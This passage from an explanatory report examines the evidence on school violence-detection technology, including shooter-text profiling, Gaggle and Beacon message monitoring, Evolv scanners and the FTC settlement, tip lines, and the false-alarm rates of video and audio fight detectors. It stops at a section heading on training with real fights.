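Researchers with few violent cases to study often compare known attackers with ordinary people. In *Profiling School Shooters*, Neuman, Assaf and colleagues (2015) compared texts by six school shooters, including a manifesto and two suicide notes, with the blogs of 6,056 young men. Their software identified the most common nouns, verbs and adjectives in each text and scored how close in meaning they were to 13 short word lists, such as "revengeful, vengeful, vindictive". Three statistical models then ranked the texts by how likely a shooter was to have written them. When the researchers averaged the three rankings, all six shooters were in the top 210, or about 3% of the collection.

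That is a likelihood ratio of about 30, seven times that of COMPAS. But the study compared shooters' last writings with everyday blogs, so a program that could only tell a suicide note from a blog post might have done nearly as well. A school would need to tell a future attacker from the many other furious or despairing teenagers who never attack anyone, and the study had no such comparison group. Even if the result carried over to schools, flagging 3.4% of 50 million students would produce 1.7 million alerts.

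The study also tested its models on the collection used to build them. One model used 13 scores to pick out six shooters and ranked the same texts it had learned from, so it could fit quirks of those six. The other two used cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, but every text still came from the same six shooters and the same set of blogs. One of these two ranked a shooter as low as 762nd. Averaging the rankings gave the best result, but the researchers could know that only after trying it. Neuman and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond the study and that the share of false alarms in real use is unknown.

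Larger datasets can have the same weakness. If a developer films fights in one corridor and randomly splits the clips between training and testing, the software may score well partly because it has learned what that corridor looks like.

Test sets in which half of the cases are violent cause a different kind of error, because they overstate the share of alerts that would be correct in real use. If software flags 95% of fights and 5% of harmless clips, 95% of its alerts on such a set are correct. At the imaginary school, where one clip in 168,000 showed a fight, only about one alert in 8,800 would be correct. A developer can still fairly report the sensitivity (95%) and false-positive rate (5%) from a balanced set, since neither depends on the proportion of violent clips. But the choice of harmless clips matters, and a set without play-fights would make the software look better than it is.

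The last of these designs tests the software against staff concern instead of actual violence. Suppose reviewers would find 1,000 of a million messages worrying, and the writer of one of those goes on to hurt someone. Software that matched the reviewers perfectly would have a PPV of 100% for worrying messages and 0.1% for violence. Concern may be the right target if the school only wants to know whom to check on, but it's a poor basis for claims about predicting attacks, especially if the reviewers saw the software's flag before they decided.

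### Counting attacks that did not happen

Companies sometimes report how many lives they have saved or attacks they have prevented. Usually the company or its customer decides what to count, and both would like the total to be large. Even a simpler count can be hard to interpret. A spokesperson for ZeroEyes, which sells gun-detection software for cameras, told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". Spotting a toy gun may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not prevent a shooting, and not every pupil with a real gun plans to fire it.

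An auditor who accepts a claim of an "attack prevented" would have to believe that the person would have attacked, that the response to the alert stopped them, and that nobody else would have raised the alarm in time. Suppose a company lists 100 prevented attacks, but only ten of those people would have attacked. If the response stopped five of them, and a classmate would have reported half of those five anyway, the company's software prevented two or three attacks. These figures are invented, but nobody can replace them with real ones if the company publishes only its total of 100.

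Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), in *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings*, show what more careful counting looks like. They used Silva's data on 546 mass shootings and plots in the United States between 2000 and 2019, of which 176 targeted schools or colleges. To be included, one or two people had to have killed, tried to kill or intended to kill at least four others in a public or populated place within 24 hours, with at least some victims chosen at random or for what they symbolised. Each case then went into one of four categories:

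| Outcome | Definition | School cases |
|---|---|---|
| Foiled | Someone stopped the plan before the attack began | 94 |
| Failed | The attack began but injured or killed no victims | 16 |
| Attempted | At least one victim injured or killed, but fewer than four killed | 52 |
| Completed | Four or more victims killed | 14 |

Silva and Greene-Colozzi also recorded what stopped each of the 110 foiled and failed attacks. In 72 cases, the attacker had spoken or written about the plan. In 19, somebody noticed suspicious behaviour or found planning materials. The remaining 19 include suicides, changes of heart and two guns that malfunctioned. They didn't have a separate category for monitoring software, so we can't tell from their data how often it helped. The discoveries they describe came from people: fellow students, a wife, a drugstore clerk who developed photographs of a young man surrounded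 by guns.

Even with written definitions, classifying foiled attacks depends heavily on judgement. In one plot, a 19-year-old had two guns, ammunition and a timeline for the attack. In another, a classmate overheard two 16-year-olds, who had looked up earlier shootings and ways of getting guns. Each counts as one foiled attack, though the first seems much more likely to have gone ahead. An auditor could ask a company to report separately how many cases involved only words, how many a detailed plan, and how many a weapon. Two people who don't know what the company decided should then classify each case independently. They would need the original message or footage, a record of what staff did and when, and any earlier warning from another source.

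The number of attacks also depends on the definition. Silva's data contain 66 school attacks with casualties in 20 years, while Densley and Peterson's contain 35 in 26 years, partly because Silva includes colleges. Still, the 94 foiled plots provide a rough check on sellers' claims. They average fewer than five a year nationwide, however they were discovered. Schools may have handled other plots quietly, but a company that claims to have prevented dozens of shootings a year should be able to explain why almost none appear in data like these.

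Including foiled plots gives testers more cases than attacks alone, but it can make a program look more sensitive than it is. If a program flagged something the plotter or attacker had written in each of the 176 school cases in Silva's data, the lower limit on its sensitivity would rise to 98%. But most of the foiled plots came to light because the plotters talked, so they are the easiest cases to find. The program could do very well on them and still miss attackers who keep quiet.

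### What a sound test would involve

In a sound test, the buyer and an outside evaluator write down what counts as a case before anyone sees results. A case might be a punch or kick that is visible on video or recorded in the school's incident book, for example. They also fix the threshold, the length of the trial and the results that would lead the school to reject the system. Otherwise the company can wait for the results, then choose the threshold that makes its system look best or count a shouting match as a fight.

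The software then runs silently at the site where the school wants to use it. It records its alerts, but school staff don't see them, so the alerts can't prompt interventions that hide whether violence would have occurred. An outside reviewer should still read the alerts as they arrive, because ignoring a typed plan to kill someone would be indefensible. The reviewer should pass on anything that looks urgent and mark those cases for separate analysis.

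A one-month trial is long enough to measure false alarms but not sensitivity. An average US public school records fewer than ten violent incidents a year, so it would see about one during the trial. Thirty schools might see about 30, which is just enough to show that sensitivity is at least 90% if the software catches them all. A school can test gun detection by having someone carry a replica past each camera in different lighting, provided it warns the police first. Staged fights are less useful for testing fight detection because actors fight differently from angry teenagers.

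The evaluator should also look for misses among the unflagged cases and compare error rates between groups of pupils, though these comparisons are uncertain for small groups. If a school has 60 pupils from one minority and none of them gets a false alarm, the group's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. The school should publish how much the software scanned, how many alerts it raised, how many of those alerts were discarded on review, how many reached staff or the police, and how many turned out to involve violence.

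Any buyer can do much of this. A single school can insist on a silent month, fix the definitions and threshold, count the alerts, compare them with its own incident book and publish the totals. It should repeat the exercise after a major software update. Comparing groups usually requires several districts to pool their data. Sampling unflagged messages takes trained readers and intrudes on privacy, because strangers would read the messages of pupils nobody suspects. No single buyer can measure how well a product catches targeted attacks.

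### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners called Evolv Express. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Because they are designed to detect weapons rather than violent intentions, they are relatively easy to test by having someone walk through with a knife.

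In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of claiming without adequate support that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. At the time, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

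The FTC's announcement doesn't define that rate. It probably means that about half of the people carrying nothing dangerous set off the scanner. If it meant instead that half of the alarms were false, the other half would have found weapons, which would be a remarkably high PPV for a school entrance. Even a trained reader can't be sure which meaning is correct, so definitions are best fixed before a test.

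The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case and settle it. The settlement is in the *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and a federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

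This standard is useful, but it applies only to what Evolv says about its products. It doesn't require Evolv to test each scanner at each school or publish error rates. The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because the pilot had given them a chance to see the scanner's mistakes.

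The school in Utica, New York, where the stabbing took place went back to ordinary metal detectors. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that investors also sued Evolv, accusing it of misleading the market about its main product and its testing, among other things. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval on 16 April 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for 24 September, according to *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, a page from Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a law firm that represents investors. In August, Evolv Technologies (2026) announced a proposed settlement of further shareholder suits.

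Evolv kept growing despite this. The company told Undark that it screens 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026. Undark also reports that Evolv's scanners have found real weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025.

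### How many products have independent tests?

Very few school-safety systems appear to have been rigorously studied, though none of the reviews gives a percentage. Education Week (2018) quotes a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that rigorous research on school-safety technology was "virtually nonexistent". The market has since grown much faster than the evidence. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or anywhere else. It also describes a 2024 review by Brazilian researchers, who started with about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapons identification and found only 13 that dealt with computer vision in schools and other public spaces. The review noted a lack of studies in specific educational settings.

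Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies whose software monitors what pupils do online, and described a "dearth of research" on whether such products prevent harm. Ten of the companies said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, and six said that people reviewed the alerts. Marketing pages are unreliable even for basic facts like these. The study lists Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, although Gaggle told US senators in detail how its reviewers work.

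## What have checks of software that reads students' messages found?

Most of this software reads accounts that the school already controls. Gaggle's product connects to a district's Google or Microsoft accounts through an interface that the district authorises, so nobody has to install anything on a pupil's laptop. Other companies install a program on the laptop or an extension in its browser, which lets them see searches and websites too. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 companies they examined offered monitoring at any hour and in any place, and six monitored at least some activity on pupils' personal accounts.

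Monitoring software can flag a message even if the student deletes it. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes two students at a Florida high school that was trying out Lightspeed Alert. They typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it, but the software had already flagged it. According to a student journalist at the school, someone came for the two students about five minutes later.

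### Keyword lists and trained models

The older way of scanning text flags every item that contains a word from a keyword list. A list that includes "kill" would flag both a death threat and an essay on *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A trained model also scores the surrounding words.

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, switched on Gaggle in November 2023 and ran it alongside its old keyword filter. In the first few weeks the filter produced 546,572 detections and Gaggle produced 408, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Staff received alerts for 188 of the 408. The district's spokesperson said that most of the keyword detections were false because the filter could not judge context. That is surely right, and Gaggle's smaller number is an advantage because no school could read half a million detections.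 But the comparison shows only that Gaggle flagged far less. Someone would have to search the other detections for real threats to find out whether Gaggle had missed any.

GoGuardian Beacon, a rival product, also uses models trained on labelled examples, according to GoGuardian's *How Beacon Works*. The company says Beacon can detect violent thoughts, planning and preparation. GoGuardian's *Threats & Violence Categories* (2021) lists "how to kill the entire school" among the searches that trigger an alert, but also "how to stop bullying", which seems much more likely to come from a victim than an attacker.

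Beacon's alerts include the pupil's browsing history from the 15 minutes before and after the flagged item, and any screen captures. This context could help a lot, since a question about transporting a firearm means something different among searches for hunting licences. Beacon sorts its alerts into five phases. Schools must receive notifications of "active planning" but can turn off the other four, so two schools with identical pupils could report very different numbers of alerts.

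GoGuardian says that school staff always decide whether to intervene. But WHYY, a Philadelphia broadcaster, reports that its Beacon software can notify parents and the police in some cases, and that GoGuardian's own crisis team handles urgent alerts when nobody at the school can. Of the 14 companies O'Daffer and colleagues examined, only Gaggle and Netsweeper said their own staff might contact the police after hours.

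### What Lawrence and Vancouver counted

In Lawrence, Gaggle recorded minor matters such as swearing without alerting anyone, and only nine of the first 188 alerts were urgent enough for a phone call. Some schools still felt overwhelmed, partly because the district had not trained its mental health staff or told them what to expect.

On 1 December, an alert about threatening language in a student's email account led to a brief lockdown at one of the district's high schools. Officials then determined that nobody had made a threat. Although the alert was a false alarm, the district said the system had "worked as intended", which is fair if its purpose is to prompt adults to investigate.

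Lurye and the Associated Press later obtained records of more than 1,200 alerts that Gaggle sent the district over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the alerts, about one in six, came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and it flagged a photography class for nudity that was not there. The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

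So staff saw a reason to act on a little over a third of the alerts. This is the closest figure to a PPV that any district has released, but it covers anything an adult should deal with. The records mix violence with self-harm, drugs, nudity and bullying, and nobody has published the share of violence alerts that were non-issues. It is also impossible to tell from the records how many threats Gaggle missed. The homework figure is more reliable than the others because it depends less on how cautious a particular principal was, although a student can put a real threat in an essay.

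Vancouver, in Washington state, is the one district with a separate figure for violence. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, found that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students there, about 10% of enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. The reporters could read the flagged material because the district accidentally gave them almost 3,500 student documents without removing the names. Over 1,000 of the documents that Gaggle flagged concerned suicide, and just under 800 concerned violent threats. If both counts refer to the released documents, violent threats accounted for less than a quarter of them.

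Bryan and Lurye judged many of the alerts serious and many others false. The false ones included alerts about an essay on the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. At the district's arts school, Gaggle flagged communications from about one student in four. One sophomore had to explain herself in the principal's office because her short story included a mildly violent scene. The rate may be high because art students write more fiction, but the reporters did not test this.

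Whether the 800 violence alerts were correct depends on what they were supposed to predict. At the rate Densley and Peterson found, a district with 22,000 students would have an active-shooter attack about once in 1,900 years, so almost none of the flagged documents can have come from a student about to carry one out. Some may well have been written before a fight, since fights are thousands of times more common, but no published figures link the alerts to what the writers did next.

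The table adds two other districts that use Gaggle, from the same two investigations.

| District | Period | What was counted | Alerts for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | Over 1,200 alerts | No figure |
| Vancouver, Washington | 12 months | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | Nearly 800 documents |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment | No figure |
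| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 alerts | No figure |

Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students, so its count works out to little more than one alert a year per 1,000 students. Vancouver, Washington, flagged about 100 students per 1,000. Differences in student behaviour don't explain this roughly 80-fold gap. Most likely, Polk County's figure covers only the alerts that reached its school safety programme, while Vancouver's also includes minor ones. A low alert count may therefore reflect a district's settings and record-keeping more than how well the software works.

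The districts don't seem to have checked either. In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* (2024), Budington used a public-records request to ask the Lawrence district for any audit of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias. The district had none, and the only record on effectiveness it could offer was a summary of how many alerts of each kind it had received. Owasso's officials told Bryan and Lurye that they don't measure the software's effectiveness but believe it has saved lives.

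The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) reports that the district, which students are suing over the scanning, switched to a tool from ManagedMethods to save about $35,000 a year. The new tool appears to have no human reviewers. The Gaggle figures are therefore a poor guide to how the scanning affects Lawrence's students now, and if the software alone decides what to send, staff may have more harmless items to sort through.

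### What independent researchers have measured

Researchers outside the companies have looked mainly at suicide. For the fullest review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), first published in 2023, RAND researchers examined the existing studies and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. They found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, Bryan and Lurye report. But they also described such tools as one potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site.

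RAND's researchers explained in an essay for Time that no study had followed up the students the software flagged to see whether they really were at risk, or counted the at-risk students it missed. Those two steps are needed to calculate the software's PPV and sensitivity, respectively.

Another study, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used data from Bark, a company whose free tools cover more than five million children. It examined which online warning signs came before suicide-related behaviour, not violence towards others. In March 2025, Bryan and Lurye reported that no independent research showed that this kind of software measurably reduced suicide or violence. O'Daffer and colleagues described the same lack of research that July. None of these studies measures whether software that reads students' messages can predict or prevent violence.

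The companies instead offer mostly their customers' opinions. When Lawrence forwarded Budington's questions, Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to an Education Week survey in which 95% of Gaggle's users said it helped keep students safe from threats. Users also reported that their safety software had helped prevent a median of one suicide per 200 enrolled students over two years.

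The last figure can't be right. One in 200 over two years is 250 per 100,000 a year. Gaggle told US senators that about 6,000 Americans aged 12 to 24 died by suicide each year before the pandemic, which is about 11 per 100,000 in a population of roughly 55 million. The survey figure would mean that, without the software, suicide among these students would have been more than 20 times as common as it was among young Americans generally. The staff who answered were presumably sincere. When they see a frightening message and intervene, and the child lives, it is natural to conclude that the alert saved a life.

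GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has kept 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. That total combines self-harm with violence and, like any count of events that did not happen, is hard to verify.

### Social Sentinel on campus

The most thorough outside check of actual alerts examined Social Sentinel, the older product that at least 38 colleges used to search public social media posts. Pulitzer Center's *The Black Box* (2022) presents this investigation by the Dallas Morning News and a reporting programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The reporters asked dozens of public colleges for their alerts, and four supplied the text of more than 4,200 flagged posts from 2015 to 2019. None seemed to contain a serious, imminent threat of violence or self-harm.

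The reporters found no serious threats among the 4,200 flagged posts, which included song lyrics about shooting stars, a Bible verse about lions, and a tweet about a fishing tournament with a spear gun as a prize. If these posts were typical and the reporters read them correctly, the share of alerts containing a serious threat was probably no higher than one in 1,400. The reporters, like the software, had only the text, so they could have mistaken a real threat for a joke.

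People who handled the alerts gave similar estimates. The police chief at the University of North Texas defended the product but thought that 99.9% of its alerts needed no action. An administrator at North Carolina A&T estimated that 90% were false positives. The company announced that it had cut irrelevant alerts by more than half, then by 80%, then by 90%. Gulf Coast State College in Florida received an alert about Hamburger Helper two months after the last announcement.

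Colleges ignored many of the alerts, as Axelsson's research on alarms would predict. Over six months in 2020, Kennesaw State University opened only 34% of the alerts it received. A former company employee said so many customers ignored their alerts that staff deleted the silliest ones every day without anyone noticing.

Some users found the service valuable. BuzzFeed News' earlier *Your Dumb Tweets Are Getting Flagged* concluded that it might give schools some useful intelligence among a great many false positives. A former police chief at Florida State University credited the service with saving a student's life, but he had also produced marketing material for the company, and the university would not answer questions about the incident. Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, called the newspaper's findings inaccurate, speculative and significantly outdated.

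It is reasonable to object that the Social Sentinel evidence is outdated, because the service judged isolated posts, often by strangers, with the language software of the 2010s. Current models are far better at recognising song lyrics, and one-third of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence needed action, a much better record than any the colleges described. But even a model that never mistook a lyric for a threat would still have to distinguish serious threats from other angry messages. Newer products may be good at this, and the companies could show it by publishing a test. Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022) also found that some campus police forces used Social Sentinel to follow student protests, a use well beyond detecting threats.

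### When a wrong alert still helps

School staff often say accuracy is the wrong thing to worry about. A counsellor at a Vancouver high school told Bryan and Lurye that an alert lets her start a relationship with a student she may not have met before. Another counsellor said families often don't know their child is struggling. A superintendent told RAND's researchers that the software finds students whom no adult was watching. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff found Gaggle helpful during a pilot, but the school board later dropped it over the risk of exposing students' private lives.

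Suicidal thoughts are far more common than attacks, which makes it easier for software to flag them without mostly false alarms. More than one in ten college-aged Americans reported serious thoughts of suicide in the years before the pandemic. At a base rate of 10%, a system needs a likelihood ratio of 9 for half of its alerts to be right, compared with 999,999 for an event that affects one student in a million. The same software could therefore be quite good at finding unhappy teenagers even if it is hopeless at finding future attackers. A student who writes a violent story may not be dangerous but may still welcome someone checking on them.

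Gaggle describes cases where much more was at stake. In one, from its letter to the senators, a Texas principal received an alert on a Friday evening and reached a girl's mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. If this happened as described, a district might accept hundreds of pointless conversations for one such intervention. A former superintendent said that a student in the Highline district near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, typed messages knowing that a staff member would read them, to ask for help.

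This argument holds if a counsellor with free time responds to the alert with a friendly question, but not if the alert leads to an arrest or a forced hospital stay. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote RAND's review, pointed out that more alerts don't prevent suicides in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, which Bryan and Lurye put at roughly the price of one extra counsellor. No one has compared what the software and the counsellor would each achieve.

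The argument is also much weaker for violence than for distress. A student wrongly flagged for self-harm at worst receives unnecessary concern, but one flagged as a possible attacker becomes a suspect. A counsellor in Vancouver said that students find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them, and a student planning an attack would have more reason than most to do so.

### Tips from other students

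In its letter to the senators, Gaggle quotes five alerts from 2021 to show what its software catches. Three are about suicide. The other two are about violence, and in both a student describes someone else's plan. One student had heard that someone meant to shoot up the school, and the other knew where a girl had hidden a knife on the bus. A tip line is a more direct way to collect what classmates already know.

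The best data come from *Firearm-Related Tips in a Statewide School Anonymous Reporting System*, a study in *Pediatrics* by Thulin, French and colleagues. They analysed tips from four school years, 2019 to 2023, in a southeastern state where every district used the Say Something system. Students report a worry by app, website or phone. Trained counsellors at a crisis centre then question the person who sent the tip, decide how urgent it is and pass it to the school, and to the emergency services if a life may be at risk. A counsellor can ask who made a threat, when, and whether he has a gun. The answers are the kind of new evidence that makes a reviewer useful, and Gaggle's reviewers can't get it because they can only reread the text.

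The system received 18,024 tips in those four years. Even if all of them had come from the state's 103 districts and none from its 156 charter schools, each district would have averaged about 44 a year. By comparison, Lawrence got more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months.

Thulin and colleagues used a list of words such as "gun", "Glock" and "shoot" to pick out 1,774 tips that mentioned firearms. About 38% of these concerned a possible school shooting and 22% a weapon that someone had seen or knew of. Counsellors classed 51% as life-threatening. What schools did next was usually modest:

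| Outcome of firearm-related tips | Share |
|---|---|
| School notified parents | 39.0% |
| School disciplined a student | 22.2% |
| School took other, non-disciplinary action | 19.5% |
| Police made a welfare check | 15.6% |
| School staff kept watch | 15.1% |

Fewer than 2% of the firearm tips, or at most about 35 in four years, led to the recovery of a weapon. The other tips were not necessarily false, because a student may have had a gun at home or made a threat without one. The study gives no false-tip rate. Under 0.5% of the firearm tips were classed as spam, but that category would not include an honest tip from a student who misheard a joke.

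Colorado's tip line, Safe2Tell, received 29,302 reports in the 2025–26 school year, according to Denver7's *Safe2Tell July report reveals mental health is a top concern* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026), which runs the programme, says that 1.8% of the reports in July 2026 were false, or about 11 of the 591 received in that quiet month. The programme classifies the reports itself, and "false" probably means deliberately untrue. If so, the 1.8% leaves out sincere reports about harmless students, which would count as false alarms in the sense used for software.

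Tip-line operators also make large claims. Say Something belongs to Sandy Hook Promise, a charity founded by relatives of victims after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The charity says the tips in the *Pediatrics* study averted six planned school attacks and prevented 38 acts of school violence. Three of the study's five authors list the charity's foundation as an affiliation. In September 2026, Sandy Hook Promise's *20 Planned School Shootings Prevented and the Ordinary Days Saved* (2026) raised the charity's overall claim to 20 planned school shootings prevented.

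The charity does have a written definition of an averted attack. It requires a report that neither the school nor the police already had, a spoken or written threat to attack a school, and access to a weapon. It doesn't require that the student intended to carry out the threat. In a country with as many guns as the United States, plenty of teenagers who make an empty threat would meet all three conditions. Six averted attacks in four years in one state is also a lot, given that Silva and Greene-Colozzi's data contain fewer than five foiled school plots a year nationwide. Some of the six may well have been real plots.

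The six came from roughly 970 tips about planned attacks, including tips that mentioned no firearm. Even if all six were real, only about one tip in 160 would have uncovered a plot that nobody else had reported. That PPV is poor by ordinary standards but extremely good for an event this rare. *Securing schools, protecting minds*, a review of efforts to keep weapons out of schools, found the study promising but noted that it relied on administrative records collected after the fact. The study did not include a comparison group of schools without the tip line.

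A tip line also does nothing if students don't use it. Texas spent $2.2 million on iWatchTexas, a statewide reporting tool that went largely unused, according to The Columbian's *Texas spends millions on unproven school safety tool few use*. The governor encouraged students and teachers to use it, but the state did not require schools to adopt or promote it. And classmates can't report a plan that a student keeps secret. Scanning software could find such a plan if the student writes it down in a school account, but nobody has published a count of how often this happens.

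## How well do cameras and microphones recognise fights and aggression?

Fights are easier to recognise with cameras and microphones than planned attacks are to find in messages, since a student can plan an attack without writing anything about it. A fight always involves movement, and most of what cameras and microphones have to recognise is already happening. The hard part is distinguishing a fight from everything that looks or sounds like one, in a building that wasn't in the software's training data.

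### How video becomes an alert

Most commercial systems are closed, but Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, published the code of a system they built themselves. It recognises fights in four steps:

1. The software keeps the latest frames in memory and, about every two seconds, passes a two-second clip to a neural network.
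2. One branch of the network receives 8 frames from the clip and picks up what the scene contains. The other receives 32 and picks up movement, because a single image of two people gripping each other could show a hug or a fight.
3. The network gives the clip three scores, for normal behaviour, fighting and vandalism.
4. If fighting or vandalism scores above 0.5, the software raises an alert and then suppresses repeats for five seconds.

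In one demonstration, the software recognised a fight about 2.9 seconds after it appeared on screen.

Developers can also smooth the results over time by counting a detection only if it persists across several frames. In Dumitru and Spînu's tests on fire and smoke, smoothing cut the share of harmless clips that caused a false alarm from 52% to 4%, and the system still detected 23 of 24 real cases. The benefit may be smaller for fights, because smoothing removes brief errors, while a play-fight keeps looking like a fight for as long as it lasts.

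Cheng, Cai and Li (2019), in *RWF-2000*, gave their network ordinary video images and a map of how far each part of the picture had moved since the previous frame. It classified 87% of test clips correctly with both, compared with 84.5% with the images alone and 75.5% with the movement map alone. Some developers instead reduce each person to a moving skeleton of joints. This removes faces, clothes and background, so it is better for privacy and less sensitive to a change of scene.

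The newest approach uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The model needs no special training on fights. The operator writes a question such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" and the software raises an alert if the answer is yes.

### How a voice becomes an alert

Sound Intelligence's aggression detector works in a similar way. Two ProPublica reporters, Kao and Gillum, bought a microphone that runs it and explained the detector's steps in *Methodology* (2019). Dozens of times a second, the software converts the sound into a set of measurements, ignoring volume, which depends on how far away the speaker is. A model trained by the company on labelled recordings then scores each fraction of a second from 0 to 1. The device raises an alert if the score stays above a threshold for long enough.

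The customer can change the threshold and the length of time, but not the kinds of sound the model treats as aggressive. The same model runs in schools, hospitals and prisons. It ignores words, so a quiet threat does not set it off, but a strained voice may, whatever the person is saying.

### The standard test sets

Researchers usually test video systems on public collections of clips. Three of the best known are RWF-2000, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced UCF-Crime, and *Not only Look, but also Listen* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced XD-Violence.

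| Test set | Contents | Share showing a target event |
|---|---|---|
| RWF-2000 | 2,000 five-second surveillance clips from YouTube | 50% |
| UCF-Crime | 1,900 surveillance videos, 128 hours | 50% |
| XD-Violence | 4,754 videos, 217 hours, from films, sports, games, surveillance cameras and other sources | 51% (63% of the part used for testing) |

These shares count whole clips or videos. In the two sets with longer videos, much of a "violent" video may be peaceful.

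Some datasets include target events other than violence between people. Only 150 of the 950 crime videos in UCF-Crime fall under fighting, assault or abuse, and another 150 show road accidents. XD-Violence also counts car accidents and explosions. A system could therefore score well overall on either dataset but poorly on fights.

Almost none of the footage from an ordinary school corridor shows a fight. Cheng and colleagues' network is 87% accurate. A single camera produces 5,040 five-second clips in a seven-hour school day, so if the network makes errors equally often on violent and harmless clips, it would raise about 640 false alarms a day. The real number could be lower, because an empty corridor is easier to classify than the harmless clips in a test set, but we can't tell how much lower from a test set that contains few empty corridors.

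The way researchers collect clips also makes the sets easier than real life. People tend to upload surveillance footage because something obvious happened in it. Cheng and colleagues found clips by searching for phrases such as "real fights", and Sultani and colleagues discarded videos in which the event was unclear. A school's cameras will film many unclear events, including shoves that may or may not be friendly. Wu and colleagues did collect many harmless videos with the same kinds of background as the violent ones, so that software couldn't score well just by recognising the setting.

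### The June 2026 audit

Software that does well on one set of cameras may fail on another. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this with four sets of footage from walkways and campuses. The detectors learned only from normal footage. An off-the-shelf image model turned each frame into a list of numbers, and the detector scored a new frame by how much it differed from the five most similar normal frames. Trying four image models with every pairing of training and test footage gave 64 tests, 48 of them on footage from a set the detector had not learned from.

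The last column of the table shows what random scores would achieve.

| Measure | Familiar footage | Unfamiliar footage | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.704 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Average equal-error rate | 0.349 | 0.502 | 0.5 |
| Median false alarms an hour at 90% sensitivity | 26,406 | 32,456 | 32,400 |

The equal-error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unusual frames the detector misses equals the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. At that threshold, the detector misclassified about a third of each kind of frame on familiar footage and did no better than chance on unfamiliar footage.

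Across all 64 tests, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour. This figure counts individual frames. Rashidi assumed ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a single mistake lasting a minute would count as 600 false alarms. At the median, the detector wrongly flagged about 89% of normal frames, which a guard would experience as one almost continuous alarm.

The image model with the highest average AUC on familiar footage, DINOv2, had the lowest on unfamiliar footage. Rashidi also tried a quite different scoring method on three of the four sets and got nearly the same results, which suggests that the problem is in the image models' output rather than the scoring method.

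The audit shows that a high AUC on familiar cameras does not guarantee a high AUC on new ones, but it is weak evidence about fight detectors because the unusual events were things like bicycles on a footpath and people running. The detector also used image models that had not been trained for this task, and it judged each frame alone, without using movement or smoothing.

This type of detector needs only normal footage for training, and a school could easily record some from its own cameras before switching the system on. Rashidi's argument that real surveillance always involves new cameras is therefore too strong here, and the column for familiar footage is the fairer one. Even in that column, the median detector flagged about 73% of normal frames to catch 90% of the unusual ones.

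### Training on real fights

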